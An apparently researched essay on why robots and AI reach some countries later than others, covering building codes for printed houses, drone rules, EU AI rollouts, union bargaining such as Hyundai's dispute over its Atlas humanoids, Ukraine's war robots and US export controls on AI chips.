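Construction printers build walls by squeezing out layers of cement mix. Codes for poured concrete and brick don't cover how well printed layers bond, or the new ways of placing steel between them. American, German and Japanese authorities have approved printed houses anyway, so the obstacle in those countries is the cost of proving that a printed house is safe.

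*Building Codes and Regulation May Determine the Future Growth* (Fabbaloo, 2026) explains that most US builders of printed homes have relied on a clause that permits "alternative means and methods". They have to convince a local authority that a printed wall meets the intent of the code, and they may have to convince the next authority too. In July 2026, K4K Construction and RIC Robotics completed Sacramento's first permitted printed home in 12 days (Quirke, 2026, *Concrete home printed in 12 days could set permitting precedent*). By late September, RIC Robotics and other partners had finished printing the first approved one in Los Angeles County, also in California (Quirke, 2026, *Los Angeles County approves first printed home*).

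The International Code Council, the non-profit body behind the main American model codes, first covered 3D printing in an appendix to its residential code. States can leave out appendices, and a Washington State bill, *An Act Relating to 3D-printed building construction*, was written to require the state to adopt this one. A fuller standard for printed walls, ICC 1150, gained national approval on 15 July 2026. It includes tests of strength, durability and fire performance, and design rules for gravity, wind and limited earthquake loads, according to the Council's *Advancing the Future of Construction* (2026). Engineers can now design to a published standard instead of arguing from first principles, but local officials still have to accept the standard.

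The builders of Germany's first printed detached house, in Beckum, needed an approval for that individual project. Meyer-Brötz's *Approval for the Construction of the First 3D-Printed Detached House* describes how they sought it by following existing standards for concrete and masonry. German law also offers general technical approvals, which DIBt's *FAQs on the German regulatory system for construction products and construction techniques* lists alongside project-related ones. PERI, a German construction firm, has since completed 21 printed homes in Heidelberg. It printed the walls of the largest building in 26 working days, according to 3D Printing Industry's *PERI completes Germany's first serial 3D printed housing project using COBOD technology*.

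The Tokyo company Onocom printed a building in Japan in ten days, but the whole project took about six months. Fabbaloo's *Building Codes Continue to Challenge Adoption of Construction 3D Printing Technologies* (2026) quotes a Japanese newspaper's explanation that the law requires a certification procedure for structures made only of mortar, so the company put reinforced concrete into parts of the walls, which lengthened the work. The law does not account for the entire difference, because printing walls is only part of making a building. Reinforcement also helps buildings withstand Japan's frequent earthquakes. Weather can add work too. 3D Printing Industry's *Kizuki's two-story 3D printed home passes strict earthquake resistance tests in Japan* describes a crew having to heat the mixing water in winter and control the process precisely in summer.

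Robots that copy human methods should win approval more easily. Building codes mostly govern the finished building, so a robot that nails standard plywood to standard studs produces work that inspectors already know how to check. In 2022 Montana's regulators approved a printed wall as a replacement for a concrete-block wall, which Fabbaloo describes as a practical model for other places. If that holds more widely, prescriptive codes will favour humanoid robots that use human building methods over printers, even where printers are cheaper. Workplace safety rules would still apply to both.

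### When builders may use a method and still don't

The strongest objection to the legal explanation is that permitting a technology often does little to increase its use. Duke compared the codes of 162 American cities in 1981 with a survey of builders' practices. Of these cities, 97% used a model code, and the codes appeared to allow six well-tested ways to save money. About two-thirds of builders used the newer roof supports, and a quarter put plastic panels instead of tiles around the bath. Only about one in twenty used pre-assembled plumbing or set the studs in load-bearing walls further apart.

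Builders mostly adopted the techniques that saved the most money. Roof trusses saved more than $500 a house and pre-assembled plumbing about $50. Buyers also disliked some of the new methods, since trusses take up attic space and many people prefer tiles. Duke concluded that the market limited the use of these techniques more than government did, and found no significant link between their use and union membership. Duke's conclusion does not contradict Oster and Quigley, who studied what localities permitted in 1970, when more localities still wrote their own codes.

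*Innovation in residential construction* reached a similar conclusion after examining 14 housing innovations, which spread about as fast as innovations in other industries. It described regulation as a gateway that each one had to pass through, but found that the real barriers were union resistance and changes to how people worked.

This evidence is limited in two ways. Duke did not check whether inspectors would accept in practice what the codes allowed. The six methods were also small changes to ordinary houses, so their slow spread is weak evidence about a machine that could replace much of a building crew.

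Another reason to doubt this view is that the more rigorous studies Listokin and Hattis reviewed found that codes add 5% or less to the cost of a new house, much less than zoning probably adds. But those studies could only estimate the cost of alternatives that already existed. A code might add 2% to the cost of a conventional house while also blocking a method that would have halved that cost.

### What codes protect

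Some delay is intended. American insurers wrote the first model code in 1905 after catastrophic city fires, and Japan's *Building Standards Act* (1950) states its purpose as safeguarding life, health and property. Officials can also approve products too soon. Listokin and Hattis mention a type of insulated exterior cladding that some people think local codes accepted prematurely, leading to failures and lawsuits.

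Estimating how many lives a given rule saves is difficult, and American code writers often impose requirements without doing so, according to research from the University of California, Los Angeles, cited by California YIMBY, a group that campaigns for more housing. Without estimates, neither side can show whether a particular delay did more good than harm. The drainpipe case suggests, as a rough guide, that once a competent public agency has accepted a product, waiting years more for a code committee probably adds little safety.

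### Drone deliveries in Rwanda and the United States

Drones are easier to compare across countries than houses, because the same company can fly the same aircraft in two countries. Zipline, a Californian company, began flying blood to hospitals in Rwanda in October 2016 under an agreement with the government. By the end of 2018 it had opened a second base to reach the east of the country.

The first general American rules for small commercial drones took effect in August 2016. They required a pilot to keep each drone in sight and to fly only one at a time, which ruled out most delivery businesses. Companies could apply for exemptions, and Wing, a sister company of Google, won certification as an airline in 2019 and began deliveries in a Virginia town. The Federal Aviation Administration did not propose general rules for routine flights beyond the pilot's sight until August 2025, almost nine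 years after Zipline's first deliveries in Rwanda.

American customers could therefore buy drone deliveries years before the permission date. The law seems to have delayed scale more than the first sale.

Rwanda also offered more than permission to fly. Its government paid for the deliveries, and its hilly roads made fast flights valuable to hospitals that needed blood. American suburbs have good roads, delivery vans and far busier skies. A country that copied Rwanda's rules but had no paying customer might have seen no drone deliveries.

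### AI products that reach Europe late

Several AI products have been released later in the European Union (EU) than in the United States. Google opened its chatbot Bard to American and British users in March 2023 and to EU users in July, after Ireland's data protection regulator had raised questions. Apple released its Apple Intelligence features in the United States in October 2024 and on iPhones in the EU about five months later. Apple blamed the delay on the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law. Meta released its AI assistant in the EU about eighteen months after its American release.

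These delays are short compared with the 18 years for plastic pipe, and much of the evidence for their cause comes from companies that wanted the laws changed. But the delays are hard to explain by a lack of skills or infrastructure, since Europeans had the phones, the networks and the demand. Common rules can also help a company, because one set of changes lets it launch in all 27 EU countries.

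The EU's AI Act is a poor explanation for these particular delays. Its main duties for "high-risk" systems have not begun. The Act originally applied them from August 2026 to stand-alone systems, which include AI used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports, postponed them. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates:

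| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Built into products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Part of the reason was that the technical standards were not ready. Companies would have faced a legal duty with no agreed way to show they had met it, much like the builder of a printed house before ICC 1150. The amendment also gave governments until August 2027 to set up regulatory sandboxes, according to the law firm VdA. In a sandbox, companies can try out AI systems under a regulator's supervision. Some companies will therefore wait longer for this help as well as for the rules.

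The postponement makes it easier to test whether the high-risk duties deter employers from using AI. Bick and colleagues measured the gap in workplace AI use between Americans and Europeans in 2025 and 2026, before any of these duties applied, so compliance with them cannot have caused the gap. Employers might have caused it by avoiding tools that they expected to become costly. If the duties themselves deter employers, the use of AI in hiring should grow more slowly in the EU after December 2027 than in otherwise similar countries without such duties.

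## The view that wages, ageing and union power set the date

In a low-wage country, a machine that works well and is legal can still cost more than the workers it would replace, which is reason enough for the country to wait. Few people deny that wages matter, and the main dispute is whether unions delay or speed up the adoption of robots.

### When a robot costs less than the workers it replaces

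A firm gains from buying a robot when the robot's yearly cost is lower than the wages it saves:

$$(r + d)P + m < n\,w$$

Here $P$ is the robot's price, $r$ the interest rate, $d$ the share of the price lost to wear each year, $m$ the yearly cost of upkeep, $n$ the number of workers the robot replaces and $w$ the yearly cost of one worker.

Suppose a humanoid costs $100,000 and lasts five years, so $d$ is 20%, and the firm borrows at 5%. Assume upkeep is $10,000 a year, based on an estimate of up to $9,500 reported by the Korea Times (2026) for a humanoid such as Atlas, made by Hyundai's subsidiary Boston Dynamics. The robot then costs $35,000 a year. If it runs day and night, it can fill one post across three shifts and replace three workers. The wages below are invented.

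| | High-wage country | Low-wage country |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost of one worker | $60,000 | $8,000 |
| Wages saved by replacing three workers | $180,000 | $24,000 |
| Yearly cost of the robot | $35,000 | $35,000 |
| Highest price at which the robot pays | $680,000 | $56,000 |

Only the firm in the high-wage country buys the robot. If robot prices fall by 15% a year, they take about 15 years to drop from $680,000, the break-even price in the high-wage country, to $56,000, the break-even price in the low-wage country. Wages alone could therefore delay adoption in the low-wage country by about 15 years. A robot that worked only one shift would never save money there, even if it were free, because its upkeep would cost more than the worker.

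The calculation assumes that the robot costs the same everywhere, which seems roughly right. *Institutions, Holdup and Automation* (Presidente, 2022) cites evidence that robot prices differ very little among six large economies. Interest rates and repair costs probably vary more. Firms also buy robots for reasons other than wages, such as improving precision or keeping people away from dangerous work.

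### Robot density and ageing

Wages alone do not explain robot adoption, since the ranking of countries by robot density (industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees) does not closely match their ranking by pay. For 2023 the International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, reported densities of 1,012 in South Korea, 770 in Singapore, 470 in China, 429 in Germany, 419 in Japan and 295 in the United States, against a world average of 162. American factory workers earn more than Korean or Japanese ones, yet American factories had fewer robots per worker.

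China's place in that ranking depends on who counts as a manufacturing employee. It had about 1.76 million industrial robots in 2023, so a density of 470 per 10,000 employees implies roughly 37 million employees. China's economic census counts around 100 million people in manufacturing, which would put the density at about 175, well below the American figure. This makes China weaker evidence against the wage explanation than it first appears.

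Presidente found that the United States was already behind in 2013, when it used fewer robots per manufacturing employee than most other members of the OECD, a group of mainly rich countries. Countries differ partly because of what they make, since car makers use almost half of all robots in the OECD. But large gaps remain within single industries. In electronics, Korea and Japan had almost 800 robots per 10,000 employees, while other OECD countries had 150 or fewer.

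In *Demographics and Automation* (2022), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo argue that ageing gives factories more reason to buy robots, because people between 21 and 55 do most manual production work and become scarcer as a population ages. They measured ageing as the change in the ratio of workers aged 56 and over to workers aged 21 to 55, and found that it alone accounts for about 35% of the variation between countries in robot adoption. Within the United States, a ten-point rise in local ageing was associated with a rise of about 6.5 percentage points in the presence of integrators, the firms that install robots.

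Robots can hardly have caused the ageing, but something else might have caused both ageing and robot adoption. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore also predicted ageing from birth rates decades earlier, which decisions to adopt robots in the 1990s could not have influenced. This makes the result more convincing than a comparison of old and young countries, although low birth rates may have other effects, such as more schooling per child. They also found that countries that age faster develop more automation technology, which may help younger countries later if they can import the machines instead of paying to develop their own.

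### How a strong union could lead a firm to buy robots

A common argument is that unions delay automation because their members have the most to lose from it. Unions can strike, negotiate contracts that limit automation, or lobby for restrictive rules, as American building unions have done with local building codes and drivers' groups are now doing with robotaxis.

The opposite case rests partly on holdup, the risk that workers bargain for higher pay after a firm has put money it cannot recover into equipment. A car maker that has bought presses to stamp one model's doors can do little else with them. If its workers walk out, it loses most of what it spent, and the workers know this when they negotiate.

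Presidente's model puts this into an equation for the wage:

$$w = \beta\,[\,pf(k) - rk(1-\sigma)\,]$$

One worker produces output worth $pf(k)$ using equipment that costs $rk$. If production stops, the firm loses a share $\sigma$ of that equipment cost. Workers get a share $\beta$ of everything the firm would lose in a stoppage, where $\beta$ is their bargaining power, between 0 and 1. Suppose a worker produces $200,000 a year with equipment that costs $100,000 a year.

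| | Firm can recover all of the equipment cost ($\sigma = 0$) | Firm loses 80% of it ($\sigma = 0.8$) |
|---|---|---|
| Weak bargaining power ($\beta = 0.2$) | $20,000 | $36,000 |
| Strong bargaining power ($\beta = 0.5$) | $50,000 | $90,000 |

A robot that could do the worker's job for $70,000 a year would save the firm money in only one of these four cases, where workers are strong and sunk costs are large. Stronger bargaining power raises the wage by $30,000 when the firm can recover its investment and by $54,000 when it can't recover most of it. The model therefore predicts that strong unions will lead firms to adopt the most robots in industries with large sunk costs.

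Presidente tested this with data from 53 countries between 1993 and 2013. Countries where more workers belonged to unions in 1994 added more robots per worker over the next two decades. So did countries whose constitutions protected labour rights more strongly. As the model predicts, the link between labour-friendly institutions and robots was strongest in industries with large sunk costs.

That last comparison is the most informative part of the study, because a simple correlation between unions and robots might only show that rich European countries have both. Presidente asked whether the difference between industries with high and low sunk costs is larger in countries with strong labour institutions. This controls for anything that affects all of a country's industries equally in a given year, such as its general level of education.

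The evidence still doesn't establish cause. Presidente notes that the data cannot rule out other explanations, and that they cover whole industries, so differences between firms may not show. They also count each robot as one unit, whatever its size or complexity. Japan fits the theory poorly. Unions there cover well under 20% of workers, yet its car industry had about 1,000 robots per 10,000 employees in 2013, as many as in France, where union coverage is almost complete. Japan's ageing population may explain why it uses so many robots.

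Labour-friendly institutions had the opposite effect on most other equipment. A firm cannot escape holdup by buying machines that still need operators, so it buys fewer of them. In countries with high union membership, car makers tend to have many robots but relatively little equipment per worker overall. An AI assistant that helps office staff is more like a machine with an operator than a robot, so the same theory might predict slower adoption of assistants in Europe than in the United States. But the effect should be small, because a firm sinks little money into a software subscription and can cancel it.

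### Employee representation inside firms

Research on individual workplaces avoids some of the problems with industry data. Presidente describes a 2022 study by Filippo Belloc and co-authors which found that establishments with stronger employee representation used more automation technology, and that the link was stronger where workers and management cooperated more. Holdup alone can't easily explain the role of cooperation, because it involves conflict over pay. Perhaps workers who trust their managers object less to robots and help make them work.

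Belloc and co-authors' international data cover a single point in time, so they cannot show whether representation or automation came first. Their other data follow the same firms over several years, but only in Italy.

*Organized Labor Versus Robots?* (Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker, 2025) used much more detailed records from Germany. Workers in a German plant with at least five permanent employees may elect a works council. The council can veto dismissals unless a labour court overrules it, and management must consult it about new technology. Unlike a union, it has no formal power to negotiate wages.

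The study looked at plants that installed their first robots between 2015 and 2018. It matched each worker there with a similar worker in the same industry and occupation at a plant that had not recently adopted robots, and tracked both over time. It did this separately for plants with and without works councils, then compared the results.

The arrival of robots made production workers about four percentage points more likely to keep their jobs, but only where there was a works council. Older workers benefited most. Councils also raised the pay of older workers and those in routine manual jobs by about 3.5%, mainly by preventing cuts. The protection mattered less where replacement workers were hard to find, because firms wanted to keep their staff anyway.

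Findeisen and colleagues also conclude that works councils did not hinder robot adoption. Among plants that adopted robots, those with councils bought better robots but not more of them, and their productivity grew faster afterwards. They also trained more of their workers than plants without councils did, and this gap widened from about 5 percentage points to about 15 around the time the robots arrived, then returned to about 5.

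This is good evidence that worker representation can change what happens when robots arrive, but weaker evidence that it affects when they arrive. The comparisons of jobs and pay begin with a plant's first robot, so they cannot show whether the works council delayed it. Findeisen and colleagues' reasoning suggests that councils sometimes do cause delays, because a firm that has to protect displaced workers will turn down robots that would otherwise be barely profitable.

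Works councils are also not randomly distributed across plants. In 2015 they covered 89% of employees in plants with more than 500 workers but only 9% in plants with 5 to 50. If plants with councils are also better managed in ways the data don't record, some of the effect attributed to councils is due to management.

### The dispute over Hyundai's humanoids

All of this evidence concerns older industrial robots, most of them mechanical arms that do one job behind a fence. The clearest case so far with humanoid robots is at Hyundai, which has large plants in both South Korea and the United States.

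In January 2026 Hyundai announced that it would put Atlas robots to work at its plant in the US state of Georgia by 2028, mainly on repetitive and dangerous tasks. On 22 January its Korean union replied that "not a single robot can be deployed at worksites without an agreement", the Korea Times reported, and accused the company of wanting to cut labour costs. The union also objected to Hyundai's plan to raise the plant's capacity from under 100,000 vehicles a year to more than 500,000 by 2028, which it saw as a way to move production out of Korea.

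Wage talks opened on 6 May. The union wanted a bonus worth 30% of the previous year's net profit and, this time, "guaranteed employment and working conditions related to AI". On 24 June more than 86% of roughly 40,000 members voted to authorise a strike, according to Lee (2026), in *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment*. Stan (2026), in *Hyundai robot strike*, gave the vote as 92% and described the AI demand as a veto over the robots. Both percentages could be right if 86% is the share of all members and 92% the share of those who voted.

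Partial strikes began on 13 July. By 21 August, when workers held their first full-day strike in ten years, they had struck 15 times for a total of 60 hours (최, 2026, *현대차 노사, 올해 임협 타결…성과급 400%+1270만원*). Because the plants run two shifts, production lines lost about 120 hours. *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (The Korea Times, 2026) cites industry estimates of 55,200 vehicles and more than 2.3 trillion won (about $1.7 billion) in lost sales. Lee (2026) gives a lower estimate of more than 1 trillion won in *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production*.

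Robots do not explain all of that. Hyundai said in July that the robots had no connection with the strikers, whose demands concerned pay and working conditions (Darth Sahara, 2026, *Hyundai заявила, что внедрение гуманоидных роботов не связано с бастующими рабочими*). Lee nevertheless described robots and AI as one of the key issues holding up a deal. 최 lists the main disagreements as pay, bonuses, the retirement age and the reinstatement of dismissed workers, and does not mention robots or AI among them.

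The two sides reached a tentative deal on 25 August. Monthly base pay rose by 100,000 won, or 4.1%, and workers received a bonus of 400% of base pay plus 12.7 million won and 15 shares each. The retirement age will rise from 60 once the law changes.

The union did not get its veto. Hyundai agreed to share information about new technologies and respond to them jointly with the union, and both sides accepted that robotics was essential to the company's future. On job security, they agreed only to discuss employment when the company rolls out new businesses, according to AsiaOne's *Hyundai Motor's union reaches preliminary wage deal, averting more strikes* (2026). The firmest commitment was to hire 500 technical workers for Korean production, 200 in late 2027 and 300 in 2028. In *로봇 공장 만든다면서 생산직 500명 채용···현대차 노사 묘한 타협*, 권 and 황 (2026) report a view that the deal was a trade between the speed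 of automation and job security. That view seems to overstate what the union won, since 500 jobs equal about 1.3% of its membership and none of the reported terms slows the deployment of robots.

Members approved the deal on 31 August without much enthusiasm. 헤럴드경제 미주판's *현대차 노사, 올해 임협 최종 타결…찬성 62%로 잠정합의안 가결* (2026) reports that 61.55% of the 31,166 who voted were in favour. Those in favour made up 48.4% of all 39,638 members.

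Hyundai has continued with its plans since then, and on 22 September it put its Atlas training centre in Georgia into full operation, according to Lee's *Hyundai Motor Group opens robot training center in US* (2026). The robots there are learning to sort car parts into the order the line needs them, and Boston Dynamics aims to have them assembling parts by 2030. Hyundai intends to use about 25,000 robots across Hyundai and Kia plants worldwide over the next few years, and is planning an American factory that could make up to 30,000 robots a year. In November Boston Dynamics was also sending Atlas to a semiconductor factory for its first real-world tests in that industry, according to The Korea Daily's *Boston Dynamics Atlas* (2026).

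If the plan holds, Hyundai will use Atlas in the United States before it does so in Korea, which fits the view that unions delay automation. But Hyundai has other reasons to start in Georgia. The plant there is new and growing, so Atlas can fill jobs that nobody holds yet, and managers can lay out the work around it. Hyundai also faces a 15% American tariff, which gives it a reason to invest there whatever its Korean workers do. And it chose Georgia before the strikes, so they cannot have caused the choice, although it may have expected labour trouble in Korea.

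### Automation limits on American docks

The contract for dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts is a clearer case of a union holding back a particular machine. The International Longshoremen's Association and the port employers agreed on it after a three-day strike in October 2024, and it runs until September 2030. It raises wages by about 62% over six years, keeps a ban on fully automated terminals and on equipment that works without human involvement, and allows semi-automated equipment only under agreed procedures that protect jobs.

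Rotterdam opened an automated container terminal in 1993. If the ban on automation lasts until the contract expires, ports on the American East and Gulf coasts will be at least 37 years behind it. West Coast ports have a different contract. A different union there accepted the employers' right to automate in 2008, and terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach have since done so, which means American law isn't the cause of the delay. Strong unions alone can't explain it either, because Dutch dockworkers have them too.

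Even without the ban, some eastern ports might not have automated. The International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body, concluded in 2021 that automated ports are generally no more productive than conventional ones. Their main advantage is lower labour costs, so their profitability depends on wages, which the eastern contract raises sharply. Docks are also a good example of holdup, because an employer can't move a harbour or its cranes when the workers walk out. The contract therefore gives employers a stronger reason to automate, even though it bans full automation.

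### Whether unions can do both

Unions can raise the demand for robots while delaying particular ones, and much of the apparent conflict in the evidence comes from measuring different things. Presidente counted all the robots that industries added over two decades. A union's three-year delay of one type of robot would hardly show in the data, especially if the union also drove up wages and so made other robots worth buying. The dock contract shows what one union did to one kind of machine, so it is little evidence of how many robots unionised industries buy overall.

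Whether a union speeds up or slows down deployment depends on how long it can keep the robot out. Suppose a robot costs $120,000 a year to own and run, its cost falls by 15% a year, and it replaces one worker. If that worker costs $60,000 a year without a union, the robot becomes cheaper than the worker after about 4.3 years. If a union has raised the worker's cost to $80,000, this happens after about 2.5 years, or 1.8 years sooner. The union therefore slows deployment only if it can then delay the robot by more than 1.8 years.

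The first Atlas robot was due to start work in a different country, two years after Hyundai's union began bargaining. Engineers were still training the robot during the talks, so the dispute may not have delayed its deployment.

A union can also change which country gets the robots first. If Hyundai responds to pressure in Korea by expanding in Georgia, Korean workers may keep robots out for a few years but lose some production to the plant that uses them. Comparing the Korean plants with Hyundai's older plants in other high-wage countries could show whether the union changed the date. The new Georgia plant is a less useful comparison because it would probably have received the robots first anyway. If Atlas starts work in Ulsan, where the union is strong, at about the same time as in those older plants, the strikes will have affected pay and hiring more than they affected when the robots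 arrived.

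## The view that war and strategic rivalry set the date

On this view, war and the fear of war affect when countries deploy machines much more than wages, skills or ordinary regulation do. They bring some machines into use years early and keep others out. An army that sends ammunition to the front by robot is mainly trying to keep a driver alive, so it will accept a machine that a factory manager would reject. Ukraine shows both effects. Its ground robots carry supplies to the front, while its government has kept the airspace closed to civil aircraft since February 2022.

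### Why an army accepts an unreliable robot

Suppose a ground robot costs $15,000, fails to deliver on one trip in three and is lost on one trip in five. Each successful delivery then takes 1.5 trips on average and uses up 0.3 robots, or $4,500. If the alternative is two soldiers in a truck who always get through but each face a 2% chance of death, the robot avoids 0.04 deaths per delivery, at $112,500 per death avoided, which most armies would pay. In a city, where a courier makes the same delivery for $10, the robot would be far too expensive. Even with a tenth of the failures and losses, it would cost about $310 a delivery.

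These numbers are invented, but they show why one machine can be ready for a war and years away from a high street.

### How Ukraine shortened procurement

In peacetime, a defence ministry usually writes a specification, tests prototypes and runs a tender before buying in bulk. Ukraine shortened or skipped most of these steps for drones. From 2023 the government approved new models after much shorter tests, dropped import duty and value-added tax on parts, and let makers earn a profit of up to 25%. From early 2025 it sent brigades about 2.5 billion hryvnias (some $60 million) a month to buy their own drones. On Brave1 Market, an online shop that opened that spring, units can also pay with points they earn for confirmed hits. Drone crews therefore help choose what they fly, and makers soon learn when Russian jamming has made a drone useless.

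Buying this way has left the army with a large, mixed collection of robots. *Ukrainian Troops Are Getting Tons Of War Robots* (Griessel, 2026) reports that Ukraine may receive 50,000 ground robots in 2026, but that they come from many makers with no common standard, which makes them hard to operate at scale. A brigade with robots from five makers, for example, needs five stocks of spare parts. Ukraine wrote specifications only after thousands of robots had reached the troops. *For first time, Ukraine is tendering ground robots to ministry-set specifications* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that the Defence Procurement Agency began its first tender for ground robots built to ministry specifications in August, and that no maker can win more than half of any class.

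### How many machines are in use

In 2025 Ukraine's defence ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million small drones that pilots fly using video from an onboard camera. The US Army, with a far larger budget, was then buying about 50,000 drones a year. *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026) reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, now puts drones' share of battlefield strikes above 95%. *Ukraine Drone Brief* (Kryzhanivska, 2026) notes that Ukraine also uses more than 300 long-range drones a day against targets in Russia, and that President Zelensky wants 1,000 a day.

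Ground robots came later. By July 2026 Ukraine had contracted for more than 22,000 of them for the year, according to *Тисячі роботизованих комплексів уже в підрозділах* (2026) in the government newspaper Урядовий кур’єр. Ground robots ran more than 25,000 missions in August, according to *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month* from UNITED24 Media, which is also government-backed. If half of the 22,000 had arrived by then, and no older robots were still running, each averaged only two or three missions that month. Many were probably broken, lost or waiting for an operator. The ministry later counted more than 203,000 supply and evacuation missions for the year, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Robotic Army Is Growing Fast*.

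Official wartime counts deserve some suspicion. In *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*, Vivdych (2026) points out that Ukraine's General Staff has counted only 3,213 since 2022. One figure may include damaged machines and the other only destroyed ones. Either figure implies that Russia, too, uses ground robots in the thousands, as this view predicts for a country at war.

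The labour explanation also fits much of this. Machines increasingly hold Ukraine's front line partly because infantry is scarce, as the headline of *‘We don’t have infantry’* (Livingstone, 2026) suggests. Ukraine also has only about a fifth of the armoured medical evacuation vehicles it needs, according to *Robots won't replace armored vehicles, says Ukrainian company that builds both* (Mukhina, 2026). The company sees robots as an addition to armoured vehicles. War caused these shortages, so the two explanations are hard to separate here.

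War alone is also not enough. Sudan has been at war since April 2023, and its armed forces rely mostly on imported drones. Ukraine had engineers, workshops and access to Chinese parts, which also matter for deployment in peacetime.

### How much the machines do by themselves

Most of Ukraine's drones and robots still have a human operator. In a common form of AI guidance, the pilot flies towards a target and marks it on the screen, and software then tracks it and steers the drone over the last stretch, even if jamming cuts the radio link. In LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026), Maksym Savanevskyi explains why this could make jamming less effective, and the article describes the use of such guidance as growing.

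Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that reached their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. At 15%, a $500 drone costs about $3,300 per hit. At 75% it costs about $670, so the guidance would be worth adding if it cost up to about $2,000 per drone. That is a strong incentive to adopt autonomy, but there is a cheap alternative that needs no AI. A drone that unrolls a fibre-optic cable behind it can't be jammed by radio either.

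AI now helps drones and missiles navigate, recognise targets and correct their route under jamming, but it cannot yet fully replace the operator, according to УНН's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку*. In one of the best-known robot operations, in December 2024, a Ukrainian brigade attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi with dozens of air and ground robots and no infantry, but people steered the machines remotely. McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, describes weapons that choose and attack targets without human intervention as the end point of a race that the war is speeding up. The evidence supports an early date for routine use of remote-controlled robots and AI help with aiming, but it does not yet support any date for routine use of machines that fight alone.

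### What happened to civilian uses

Ukrainian medics have flown blood to front-line units by drone, much as Zipline does for hospitals in Rwanda. A company would find it very hard to start the same service for hospitals in Kyiv. Civilians, including farmers who want to spray crops, need military clearance to fly drones because air defence crews cannot easily tell a civilian drone from an attacking one.

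Power shortages are another obstacle. In the spring of 2024, Russian strikes knocked out about 9 gigawatts of Ukraine's generating capacity, equal to about half of the previous winter's peak demand of 18 gigawatts. A warehouse owner who relies on a diesel generator for part of the day has less reason to install robots, and the risk that a missile might destroy the building makes lenders less willing to finance them.

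Governments outside Ukraine have also restricted civilian machines for security reasons. Many Russian regions have banned civilian drone flights, and since 2025 Russian authorities have repeatedly switched off mobile internet to hinder Ukrainian drones. These shutdowns also stop taxi apps and card payments. Denmark, which was not at war, banned all civilian drone flights for five days in the autumn of 2025 after unidentified drones appeared near its airports before a European summit.

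### American controls on AI chips

Rivals can also delay a country's deployment by refusing to sell to it. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China. The restrictions now depend on the chip, where the buyer's parent company is based and who will use the chip remotely.

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) eased the rules for selling some chips to China. Officials previously presumed they would refuse a licence. They now judge each application for chips such as Nvidia's H200 on its merits, as Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains. The seller must have a third party in the United States test the chip. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of shipments to American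 customers, and the buyer must screen remote users, according to the text in the Federal Register. Nvidia began shipping the H200 in 2024, so Chinese firms waited well over a year even for a realistic chance of a licence. The January change did not cover Nvidia's newer chips.

A Chinese company cannot avoid US export rules by building abroad, because a firm with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China needs a licence wherever it is, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*. Renting chips in someone else's data centre used to be easier, but a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 treats remote access to powerful chips as an export, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). Chinese companies that rent large blocks of these chips abroad have until 17 February 2027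 to obtain a licence or lose access, AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports. The rule also requires licences for sales to five more countries, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

Restricted chips have got past the controls. AIAIAI.FYI cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. If each chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, that is around a million chips. In May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) also told legitimate data centres that they could keep using chips they already had until further notice. Smaller chips are even harder to control. Ukrainian military intelligence reported in 2025 that Russia's V2U attack drone, which can search for targets by itself, ran on an Nvidia module.

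The controls still have an effect. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the November rule. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the chip embargo, not money. Chinese suppliers could replace only some of the missing chips, and an American official estimated that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips in 2025. China has also delayed itself by telling its technology companies to stop buying some of the chips Nvidia was allowed to sell them.

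But the controls on chips for training the largest models probably delayed the best Chinese models more than they delayed the public's use of AI. A Chinese government agency counted 515 million users of generative AI by June 2025, twice as many as six months earlier.

### Bans on foreign vehicles, drones and apps

Importing countries also impose delays. In January 2025, the US Commerce Department completed a rule that restricts Chinese-linked software in connected vehicles from the 2027 model year and hardware from 2030 (Ma, 2026, *Ford, other automakers seek licenses for China-built models*). The rule covers automated-driving software, so it keeps Chinese robotaxi firms off American roads.

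The US connected-car rule also affects American companies. Ford develops the software for its Lincoln Nautilus in the United States but installs it in China, where it builds the car, so it needs permission to keep selling a model that Americans could already buy. AsiaOne's *US connected-car rule prompts Ford, other automakers to seek licenses* (2026) reported that Ford and other carmakers were "scrambling" for authorisation by June 2026. A proposed law would also limit Chinese ownership, which could affect carmakers based outside China, according to Yu's *US connected-car crackdown widens from Chinese tech to ownership ties* (2026).

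In December 2025 American regulators stopped approving new models of foreign-made drones, although people may still fly the ones they own. Restrictions on AI models have been easier to get around. Italy blocked DeepSeek's app in January 2025, but anyone there could still download the model and run it on their own computers.

These bans fit the security explanation better than any other, because they exclude cheap, working products that customers want. But governments may also want to protect domestic carmakers, and that motive is hard to distinguish from security when the excluded cars are cheaper than domestic ones.

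### Claude Mythos and access by country

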